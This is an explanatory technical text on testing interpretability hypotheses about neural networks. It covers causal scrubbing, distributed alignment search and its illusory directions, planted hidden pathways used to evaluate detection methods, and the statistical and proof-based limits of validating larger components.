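Patching usually changes a value and checks for a predicted change in the output. Causal scrubbing instead makes every swap that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right, and checks that performance stays the same. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed the method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

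In one of their examples, the inputs are lists of three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is above 3, component B whether the second is, and component D whether at least one of them is. A fourth component, C, supposedly doesn't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows several swaps:

- A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 there too.
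- When the experimenter computes A, the second and third numbers can come from any input, since A supposedly ignores them.
- C's activation can also come from any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input, choosing randomly among the allowed replacements at every step. After many such runs, the experimenter compares the model's average loss, a measure of its errors, with the original. If *L* is the original loss, *L*(scrubbed) the loss after the swaps, and *L*(random) the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, then

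loss recovered = [*L*(random) − *L*(scrubbed)] / [*L*(random) − *L*].

A value of 100 percent means that the swaps did no harm on average.

Chan and colleagues used the method on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, these heads make "B" more likely after the next "A". The first hypothesis was plausible, but the test showed it was incomplete. It recovered only 35 percent of the small model's performance, according to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the work. The test helped improve the hypothesis, and a revised version recovered 86 percent, partly by allowing the heads to match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

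### False hypotheses that pass

The accent detector exposes a weakness in this test. Suppose the hypothesis is that only a sentence's language affects the component. Scrubbing then replaces the activation on each sentence with the activation on a random sentence in the same language. Accents appear in 92 percent of the 500 French sentences and 2 percent of the 500 English ones. The table shows how many sentences the translator treats as being in the right language before the swaps and, on average, after them.

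| Sentences | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, accents | 460 | 460 | 423.2 |
| French, no accents | 40 | 0 | 36.8 |
| English, accents | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
| English, no accents | 490 | 490 | 480.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

The gains on some sentences exactly cancel the losses on others, so the false hypothesis passes perfectly. Using equal numbers of each sentence type would not help, because the translator would be right on half of the sentences both before and after the swaps.

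Errors can also cancel when a model's answers are numbers rather than yes or no. Suppose a model should add up a list whose last number is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the model ignores the last number, a researcher replaces that number at random. Relative to the original list's sum, the error is then 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average error is still 2.

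Comparing the results on each input before averaging would reveal both problems. In the French example, the translator changes its treatment of about 93 of the 1,000 sentences. Chan and colleagues deliberately compare averages because parts of a model's behaviour may be noise, which a good explanation of its performance shouldn't have to account for. That is reasonable, but the changes in the French example aren't noise, because they depend on which sentences have accents, a feature the hypothesis leaves out.

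One of the method's developers has suggested choosing the most damaging swaps the hypothesis allows, instead of random ones. For the accent detector, every French sentence would get the activation from an unaccented French sentence, and every English sentence would get the activation from an accented English one. The translator then gets every sentence wrong, so the hypothesis clearly fails.

Scrubbing also can't distinguish two procedures that always give the same output if the hypothesis treats the whole procedure as one step. For example, the hypothesis that part of a model sorts a list will pass whichever sorting method the model uses. Defenders of scrubbing reply that this isn't an error, because such a hypothesis doesn't specify the method. A researcher who thinks the model uses a particular sorting method can match the method's intermediate steps to separate components, and the test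 can then fail if the model works differently.

In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every component depends on every detail of the input allows no swaps, so it always passes. Researchers should therefore report how specific a hypothesis is along with its score.

Chan and colleagues, who developed scrubbing, warned from the start that a wrong hypothesis could pass. One of them later said it would have been better to present scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

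### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

An IIA of 80 percent could mean that swaps fail occasionally on all kinds of input. It could also mean that the hypothesis is right for most inputs and completely wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method to tell these cases apart. It has four steps:

1. Keep the inputs that the model answers correctly.
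2. Find a component or subspace that matches the hypothesis better than chance but not perfectly.
3. Swap its activations between pairs of inputs in both directions. Link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output, then search for a large group in which about 98 percent of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group, and test swaps among those.

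An *interchange-consistent subset* is a group of inputs in which every pair has a link. Finding the largest one exactly usually takes too much computation, so Li and colleagues start from each of the ten inputs with the most links and add inputs one at a time.

In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 small to compute "(*p* and *q*) or *r*", where each letter stands for a simple comparison between parts of the input. They looked for a place that held the final answer and found a candidate with an IIA of about 0.78. The well-behaved group consisted mostly of inputs for which "*p* and *q*" was false. For those inputs the answer is *r*, which suggested that the place held *r* rather than the answer.

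The score supports this. Suppose *p*, *q* and *r* are independent and each is true half of the time, so "*p* and *q*" is true a quarter of the time. Swapping *r* gives a different output from swapping the whole answer only if *r* is false in the source and "*p* and *q*" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. This has probability 1/2 × (2 × 1/4 × 3/4) = 3/16, so a place that holds only *r* should have an IIA of about 0.81.

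When the researchers repeated the procedure on "*p* and *q*", they found a place that held *p*. They concluded that the model computes "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" rather than "(*p* or *r*) and (*q* or *r*)", which always has the same value. Swapping intermediate values can thus distinguish two procedures that always give the same output.

The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the answer. Only 24 percent of pairs had a link. The well-behaved group contained mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis usually failed for questions about the statements in between. On new prompts, selecting by position gave an IIA of 90 percent, and a classifier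 that used sparse-autoencoder directions reached 98 percent.

A high score within a group of inputs is good evidence for a hypothesis only if the concept takes different values within that group. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. Its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3 percent, but it reached about 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. They conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages without representing language in general. That conclusion may be too strong, because when both cities have the same language, the hypothesis predicts no change, and a subspace with no effect on the answer would also pass.

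The method still needs a hypothesis, and the experiments mostly test one variable at a time. But it could help find proxies that nobody has thought to list. For the accent detector, the 950 sentences whose accents match their language would all be linked to one another. The other 50 would have no links, and a researcher who read them would probably notice the accents. But if the translator relied only on accents, it would get all 50 wrong, and the first step would remove them. Someone looking for an unknown proxy should therefore keep the inputs that the model gets wrong.

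## Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall in both the RAVEL and MIB comparisons. But it can find a direction where a swap produces the predicted output through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

### How DAS trains a direction

The experimenter chooses a hypothesis, a layer and the number of dimensions to search. For a single direction *v* of length 1, a swap changes the base activations *h*(base) to

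*h*(base) + [*v* · (*h*(source) − *h*(base))] *v*.

This copies the source's value along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* as it was. Training then goes as follows:

1. Start from a random *v* and a set of input pairs, each with the output that the hypothesis predicts after the swap.
2. Swap along *v* and record the probability *p* that the model gives to the predicted output.
3. Adjust *v* to reduce the average of −log *p*, without changing the model's own weights.
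4. Repeat this many times, then measure the IIA on new pairs.

A larger subspace works the same way, with several directions at right angles to one another.

The training rewards only the output. For *v* to succeed, its value must differ between base and source, and changing that value must affect the output. A direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts of the network.

### A false route through three units

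Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit holds *x* but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

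| Swap along | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, *v* is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source's value along *v* is 5/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so the swap adds 4/√2 times *v*, which raises units 1 and 2 by 2 each. Unit 2 then contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the output. Unit 2 is a dormant pathway: it is zero on every real input, but the difference in unit 1 has switched it on. The swap along *v* has an IIA of 100 percent, the same as the swap of unit 3.

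### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used DAS to search for information about which name comes first. One search covered a block of neurons in layer 8 that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later computation. Any direction in the block therefore splits into a part that can affect later computation and a part that can't.

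They propose removing the unread part and swapping along the rest, comparing how much the two parts vary across inputs, and swapping the whole component. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. Above 100 percent, the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they swapped | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
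| Its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the neurons loses most of its effect without a part that nothing reads, and swapping all the neurons at once slightly helps the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (For the residual stream, "unread" means unread by the three attention heads that copy the name, because the later layers together read everything.)

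Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Trained directions could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the unread part of these directions eliminated the effect. They also found an effective direction in GPT-2 small after replacing the neurons' weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most neuron blocks between two communicating components, and recommend running DAS on the residual stream instead.

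### Does the check reject honest directions?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check would also reject unit 3, which does carry the signal. The output reads the combination (0, 2, 1), and the readable part of unit 3's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so 20 percent of the effect remains.

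This figure depends on whether the readable part is rescaled. Unit 3's readable part has a length of about 0.45, while the swap formula assumes a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it and write that this makes the result worse, but in this network rescaling restores the full output of 5. The check fails to single out the false route either way. With rescaling, the readable part of the false mix also gives 5, because it points in the same direction as unit 3's. Without rescaling, the mix keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than unit 3 does.

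A network with one output has only one readable direction, so the example doesn't show much about how the check performs on GPT-2's neurons. Makelov and colleagues also admit that the labels in the small network are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating the hidden units makes the mixed direction look like the unit that actually carries the input to the output. In GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would have to combine the neurons with the residual stream.

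The more general objection is that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect through the next weights, so even a good direction will often have an inactive part. Wu and colleagues regard the supposed illusions as facts about the network's geometry. They also note that swaps along the neuron direction changed GPT-2's answer just 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7 percent reduction large for one component, since several components share this task. The objection about low accuracy doesn't apply to the experiments on facts, where the swaps did change answers. If a swap stops working when the inactive part is removed, that is therefore a good reason to suspect a false route, but not proof of one.

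### With a flexible enough map, anything fits

DAS in effect rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated numbers and rotates back. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation in place of the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without further limits, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

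- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information is lost.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if the activations completely identify the input, a powerful transformation can compute what the algorithm would do and then choose activations that produce the same answer. The match is then no evidence about how the network works, because the transformation did the computing.

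The theorem only shows that such a transformation exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. In their first task, a network sees two pairs of items and should answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. IIA dropped sharply in the third layer of a small trained network when the transformation was a rotation, but was nearly perfect in every layer when it was a reversible neural network. The most powerful transformation also reached over 80 percent IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 percent.

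On the Mary-and-John task, Sutter and colleagues reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with randomly initialised Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training. However, IIA stayed at around 50 percent for one hypothesis, that the small network copies its first input. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their transformation.

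Restricting the search to linear maps makes it possible again for a hypothesis to fail. On the 410-million-weight Pythia, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, roughly in step with its performance on the task. But the restriction assumes that the model stores its concepts linearly, and the search may miss any that it stores another way. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, because there is no principled way to decide how powerful a map to allow. The restriction doesn't protect against dormant pathways either, since the false mix in the three-unit network is a linear direction. A useful control is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights and report both scores.

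### Harmless and harmful departures

A swap combines parts of two activations, and the result may not occur on any real input. Suppose a layer's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the disc. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that DAS, sparse autoencoders and adding the average difference between two classes all produce activations outside the natural distribution.

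Such a departure is harmless for many purposes if it only affects directions that the later layers ignore. If it switches on a hidden pathway, it is a problem for an experimenter who wants to know how the model normally works, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

Grant and colleagues give an example in which both a natural route and a hidden one produce the expected answer. A network answers "A" if at least one of three units is active. The third unit adds the first two of four incoming activations, subtracts the last two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It is silent on all natural inputs of both classes. The average difference between classes A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class-B activations (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit becomes

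0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The other two units stay at zero, so the answer "A" comes entirely from a unit that natural inputs never activate. For the other class-B activations, (0, 0, 1, 1), the same edit produces "A" through the first unit, which some class-A inputs activate. The success rate is 100 percent, but only half of the successes are evidence about the natural mechanism.

A departure can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of this network, the edited input still gives "A" until another activation passes 0.75. The answer then becomes a third class, C, even though on natural inputs that activation can't cause C when it is below 1. An experiment that kept this activation low would miss the problem.

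Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that pulls the swapped activations towards the average of natural activations with the intended values, to reduce departures from the natural distribution. In a seven-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight brought the activations closer to that distribution without lowering IIA. They warn that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and they don't settle how to distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

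### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful swaps used a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two tasks. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

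Each planted unit measures activity along one direction in a later layer. It switches on only if this activity exceeds the highest value found on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin. The planted units are therefore silent on every prompt, and the model's answers stay the same until an intervention pushes the activity past the threshold. Each configuration has 24 such units, of one of four kinds:

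- *Silent*: new units that affect the output directly.
- *Hijack*: units that drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed*: units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range*: units that drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including swaps of the whole activation, average differences added at various strengths, and several versions of DAS. They compared the outputs when the planted pathways were on and when they were off. An intervention that produced the intended answer only with the pathways on had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

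Liu and Chen tested whether an edited activation's distance from natural ones could detect such cases, and found that it did so poorly. They measured its distance from the nearest natural activation and from a flat surface fitted to its 30 nearest neighbours. Among successful interventions on the pronoun task, both measures had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. The surface distance did better among all interventions, including failures (0.53 to 0.84), but a researcher with a successful swap needs to tell genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones.

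Their own test looks at what happens after the edit. They first record the range of each later neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end. Then they repeat the intervention while forcing every later neuron to stay within its range. The hidden-pathway contribution is

HPC = max(0, *m* − *m*(clamped)) / *m*(typical),

where *m* is the lead of the chosen answer after the intervention, *m*(clamped) is its lead with the neurons held in range, and *m*(typical) is the median lead on natural prompts. If clamping reduces a lead of 4 to 1 and the typical lead is 3, HPC is 1.

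The table gives AUROCs for detecting swaps that succeed through the wrong mechanism. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons out of range. The last column adds a step before clamping that moves each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations.

| Model and task | Surface distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Surface and clamping, in-range |
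|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
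| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways are partly a result of how clamping works. It targets neurons outside their range, and for the silent kind of pathway it nearly amounts to switching the planted units off. In-range pathways are a better test of the method, and clamping alone mostly does badly on them. The added step helps in the larger models, but not on Qwen's pronouns, so the in-range case remains unsolved.

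### How often DAS takes the false route

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. On the is/are task, the share was 0.2 to 7 percent in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but up to 76 percent in Qwen. They also barred DAS from using the 32 main directions of natural variation and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. It still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of the pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

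In GPT-2, they then penalised DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent, while the share of successes that relied on the pathways fell from nearly all to under 5 percent. When DAS was barred from the natural signal, the penalty made false successes less common but did not eliminate them. With hijack pathways, the success rate on the pronoun task fell from 66 to 17 percent, but all the remaining successes came mainly through the planted pathways.

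In models without planted pathways, false routes seem rare. At most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions had an HPC above 1, and in Qwen none did. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded 2,232 times when barred from both its own earlier direction and the main direction of variation, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1. The exception was a similarly restricted DAS in Qwen, where about 30 percent of successes on the is/are task (49 of 154 in one setting, 47 of 155 in another) depended on neurons outside their natural range. Liu and Chen call these candidate false routes, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

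These low rates apply only to what the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the false successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range pathways. The test also covers only neurons at the last position in the text, not attention. All the interventions were on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer false directions. The results support using DAS on the residual stream, but they don't show how common false directions are inside blocks of neurons.

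### When a part does more than the whole

A different warning sign is a learned direction whose effect is larger than that of the whole activation containing it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the source activations minus the base activations. Let *w* be the list of rates at which the score of the source's answer, relative to the base's, rises with each activation. To first order, meaning that *w* stays constant over the change, swapping the whole activation raises the score by

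*e*(whole) = *w* · Δ.

Now take a complete set of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Swapping along *d*ᵢ adds (*d*ᵢ · Δ)*d*ᵢ to the activations, so its effect is

*e*ᵢ = (*w* · *d*ᵢ)(*d*ᵢ · Δ).

The pieces (*d*ᵢ · Δ)*d*ᵢ add up to Δ, so the effects add up as well:

*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ = *w* · Δ = *e*(whole).

If one direction has three times the effect of the whole, the other directions together must have about minus two times the effect of the whole.

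The remainder can be negative even when no separate mechanism opposes the concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along (1, 0), the only direction in which the input changes the activation. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of 1.207, because it also raises the second number by 0.354, which the input doesn't change. Swapping along the direction at right angles to that one lowers the second number by the same amount and has an effect of −0.207.

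If all pairs share the same *w*, and *θ* is the angle between *w* and the average Δ, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos *θ*).

The maximum ratio is 1.207 at an angle of 45 degrees. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, which allows a ratio of up to about 3.3.

DAS tends towards such directions because its usual objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. Swapping the whole activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, which is the full effect. DAS swaps had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full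 effect. When they changed only the objective, to target the full effect instead of the largest one, the result was typically within about 3 percent of the full effect.

Deeper inside six smaller models, swapping only the direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For a verb in a film review, swapping the whole activation in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9 percent of the full effect, while swapping only the DAS direction produced 86 percent. Most of the difference came from a change in how strongly later layers attended to the verb. At 4,300 locations, the DAS swap had an effect even though swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but these DAS effects were mostly small.

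### A check to report with every learned direction

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

1. Swap the whole activation at the same location and report the effect with its uncertainty. Inside the network, also measure how much this swap adds when combined with one at another position in the same layer, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Divide the learned direction's effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence for the component.
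3. If the whole activation has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't take the direction as evidence that the model uses this location.

In every case, they also repeat the swap with later attention patterns held fixed, to see how much of the effect runs through attention.

The check would flag GPT-2's neuron direction, which had an effect of 46.7 percent where the whole block had −8 percent. It would not flag the false mix in the three-unit network, where the whole activation, unit 3 and the mix each have an effect of 4. The remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has an effect of −4, so the three directions' effects add up to the whole effect, and the ratio of the mix's effect to the whole effect is exactly 1. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in other ways had a larger effect than the whole (140.7 compared with 123.6 percent).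 A high ratio therefore shows that the effect is inflated but doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

The reference also requires pairs whose predicted answer is the source's own answer. In RAVEL, for instance, a successful swap should change a city's continent but not its language, and swapping the whole activation fails this test.

### Practising on models with known circuits

Researchers can also measure how often a test is wrong by running it on a model whose mechanism they already know. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so every step has a known location. InterpBench provides transformers trained to contain known circuits. Researchers can apply DAS or another test to both right and wrong locations, count the false passes and the misses, and use those counts to set the threshold.

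Error rates from such models may not carry over to ordinary language models, whose mechanisms are probably messier. Liu and Chen's method keeps the natural computation of an ordinary model, but they know for certain only the pathway they added. Using both kinds of model would test whether a method finds the real mechanism and whether it avoids a false one.

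## Why the same test proves less about a larger component

An experimenter can run the same input edits, ablations and swaps on a single neuron and on a whole translation module, but a pass is weaker evidence for the module than for the neuron. For swaps, this follows from simple algebra.

### Swapping a whole layer always succeeds

Let *g* be the part of a network up to some layer and *f* everything after it, so the network's answer to an input *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)). If an experimenter overwrites the layer's entire activation in the base run with the one from the source run, the answer becomes

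*f*(*g*(source)),

which is the model's ordinary answer to the source input. This is true of every network, even one with random weights. A researcher who copies a whole layer from a French sentence into the run on an English one will see the model translate the French sentence. The same would happen if no part of the model detected French.

Swapping a whole layer in a transformer means swapping the residual stream at every position in the text. In late layers, a swap at the last position alone can come close to a whole-layer swap because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, all computation at that position has to pass through the residual stream there.

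The swap test also becomes easier to pass as a component grows, well before the component includes a whole layer. Suppose a layer has ten activations, two of them carry the language, and a swap works only if it includes both. A random set of *m* activations contains both with probability *m*(*m* − 1)/90, which is 2 percent for a set of two, 22 percent for five, 62 percent for eight and 100 percent for ten. A researcher who reports that a set of eight activations passed should therefore report how often random sets of eight pass.

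Large swaps can still show when information moves if the experimenter limits them to certain positions. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a model that chooses the right description for a name. The experimenters replaced the name with a wrong one, then copied activations from the original run back in. At layer 12, copying only the activations at the name restored 93 percent of the right description's lead. This fell to 56 percent at layer 16 and to nothing at layer 24, because the information had moved to a marker token. Copying the markers, names and descriptions together restored at least 86 percent at every layer, so that larger swap alone would not have revealed the move.

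*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports a similar limit for a model that can answer either from a supplied text or from what it learned in training. Whole-layer swaps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggested that the source of the answer was already fixed after layer 16. The swaps could not show which attention heads brought in the information about which source to use, or that they did so in layers 13 to 16.

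*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends starting with large components and narrowing the search. The last step is path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. Suppose component A affects the output, and component B reads from A. B may relay A's signal, or A may act directly while B strengthens or weakens the effect. An ordinary swap of A gives the same result in both cases, but path patching can distinguish them.

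### Too many inputs to test

If a component depends on nine yes-or-no inputs, there are 2⁹ = 512 cases, and an experimenter can test them all. A complete set of swaps needs only 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Even small language-like tasks come close to the practical limit for checking every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences. They chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence they could feasibly check exhaustively. For comparison, 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ sequences.

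Beyond this limit, the experimenter has to sample inputs. If a component fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. With no failures in 300 trials, the experimenter can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

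The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as those tested. Suppose one English news sentence in 1,000 contains an accented letter. An accent detector then has a 74 percent chance of making no mistakes on 300 such sentences, and the 1 percent bound is correct for news. But on restaurant menus, where perhaps half of the English sentences contain words like "sauté", it could be wrong half of the time. The bound also requires independent trials, and 300 sentences from ten articles are not independent, because sentences from the same article resemble each other.

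### Small errors add up

Suppose a module has fifty parts, and each behaves as its explanation predicts on 99 percent of inputs. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one part fails on a given input is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

To keep the chance that at least one of the fifty parts fails on an input below 1 percent, each part may fail on only about one input in 5,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that rate takes about 15,000 trials per part without a failure, and more if all fifty bounds must hold at once.

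The parts of a module may not fail independently. If each of fifty parts fails on 1 percent of inputs, the share of inputs on which at least one part fails could be anywhere from 1 percent, when they all fail on the same inputs, to 50 percent, when no two ever fail together. Testing each part separately can't distinguish these cases. The module's output may also be correct when a part fails, because other parts may compensate. An experimenter can measure the module's overall error rate directly, but that doesn't test the explanation of its parts.

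Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to prove how accurate their models were. They had worked out that the models find the largest number using an attention head that attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. They used this explanation to avoid checking all 17 million sequences, but they had to assume the worst possible value for anything it left out.

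The 151 models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. The table shows how much of this accuracy several kinds of proof could guarantee.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation, with careful limits on the rest | 70.2% | 2 million |
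| The same, with cruder limits | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention, with cruder limits | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The loss of accuracy in the lower rows comes from the proofs, since the models are the same throughout. The attention scores show how this happens. They form a table with one entry for each pair of numbers, and one pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 600 times stronger than the next. Replacing the finished table with this pattern causes little error. But the table is the product of several smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

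They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, even a researcher who understands the main mechanism may be unable to prove much about it. Still, the accuracy guarantees were tighter when the explanation was more accurate, that is, for models whose attention scores fitted the single pattern more closely.

These proofs had to be written by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to construct them from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of directions. Let *ε*ₗ be the limit on the description's error after layer *l*, *K*ₗ the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and *e*ₗ the new error that arises there. Then

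*ε*ₗ = *K*ₗ *ε*ₗ₋₁ + *e*ₗ.

If each layer can double the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own, the upper bound on the error after 20 layers is 0.01 × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 10,500. Real layers may rarely magnify errors this much, but a proof has to cover that case.

The researchers applied this method to a story-writing model with 33 million weights and obtained informative limits for single blocks of neurons, but not for the whole model. Much of the new error arises because several directions act on the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to let one direction dominate at each neuron. In the model's middle layer, keeping only the dominant direction preserved 63 percent of the description's performance, up from 10 percent before this training. This reduces one source of error, but not enough to give a useful guarantee for the whole model.

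### Some questions are hard to answer exactly

A researcher has to find a circuit before testing it. A layer of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion sets of ten, and a layer of 1,000 has about 3 × 10²³. A clever method might find the circuit without trying every set. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines when such a method can exist for networks made only of layers of neurons. Transformers also contain such layers.

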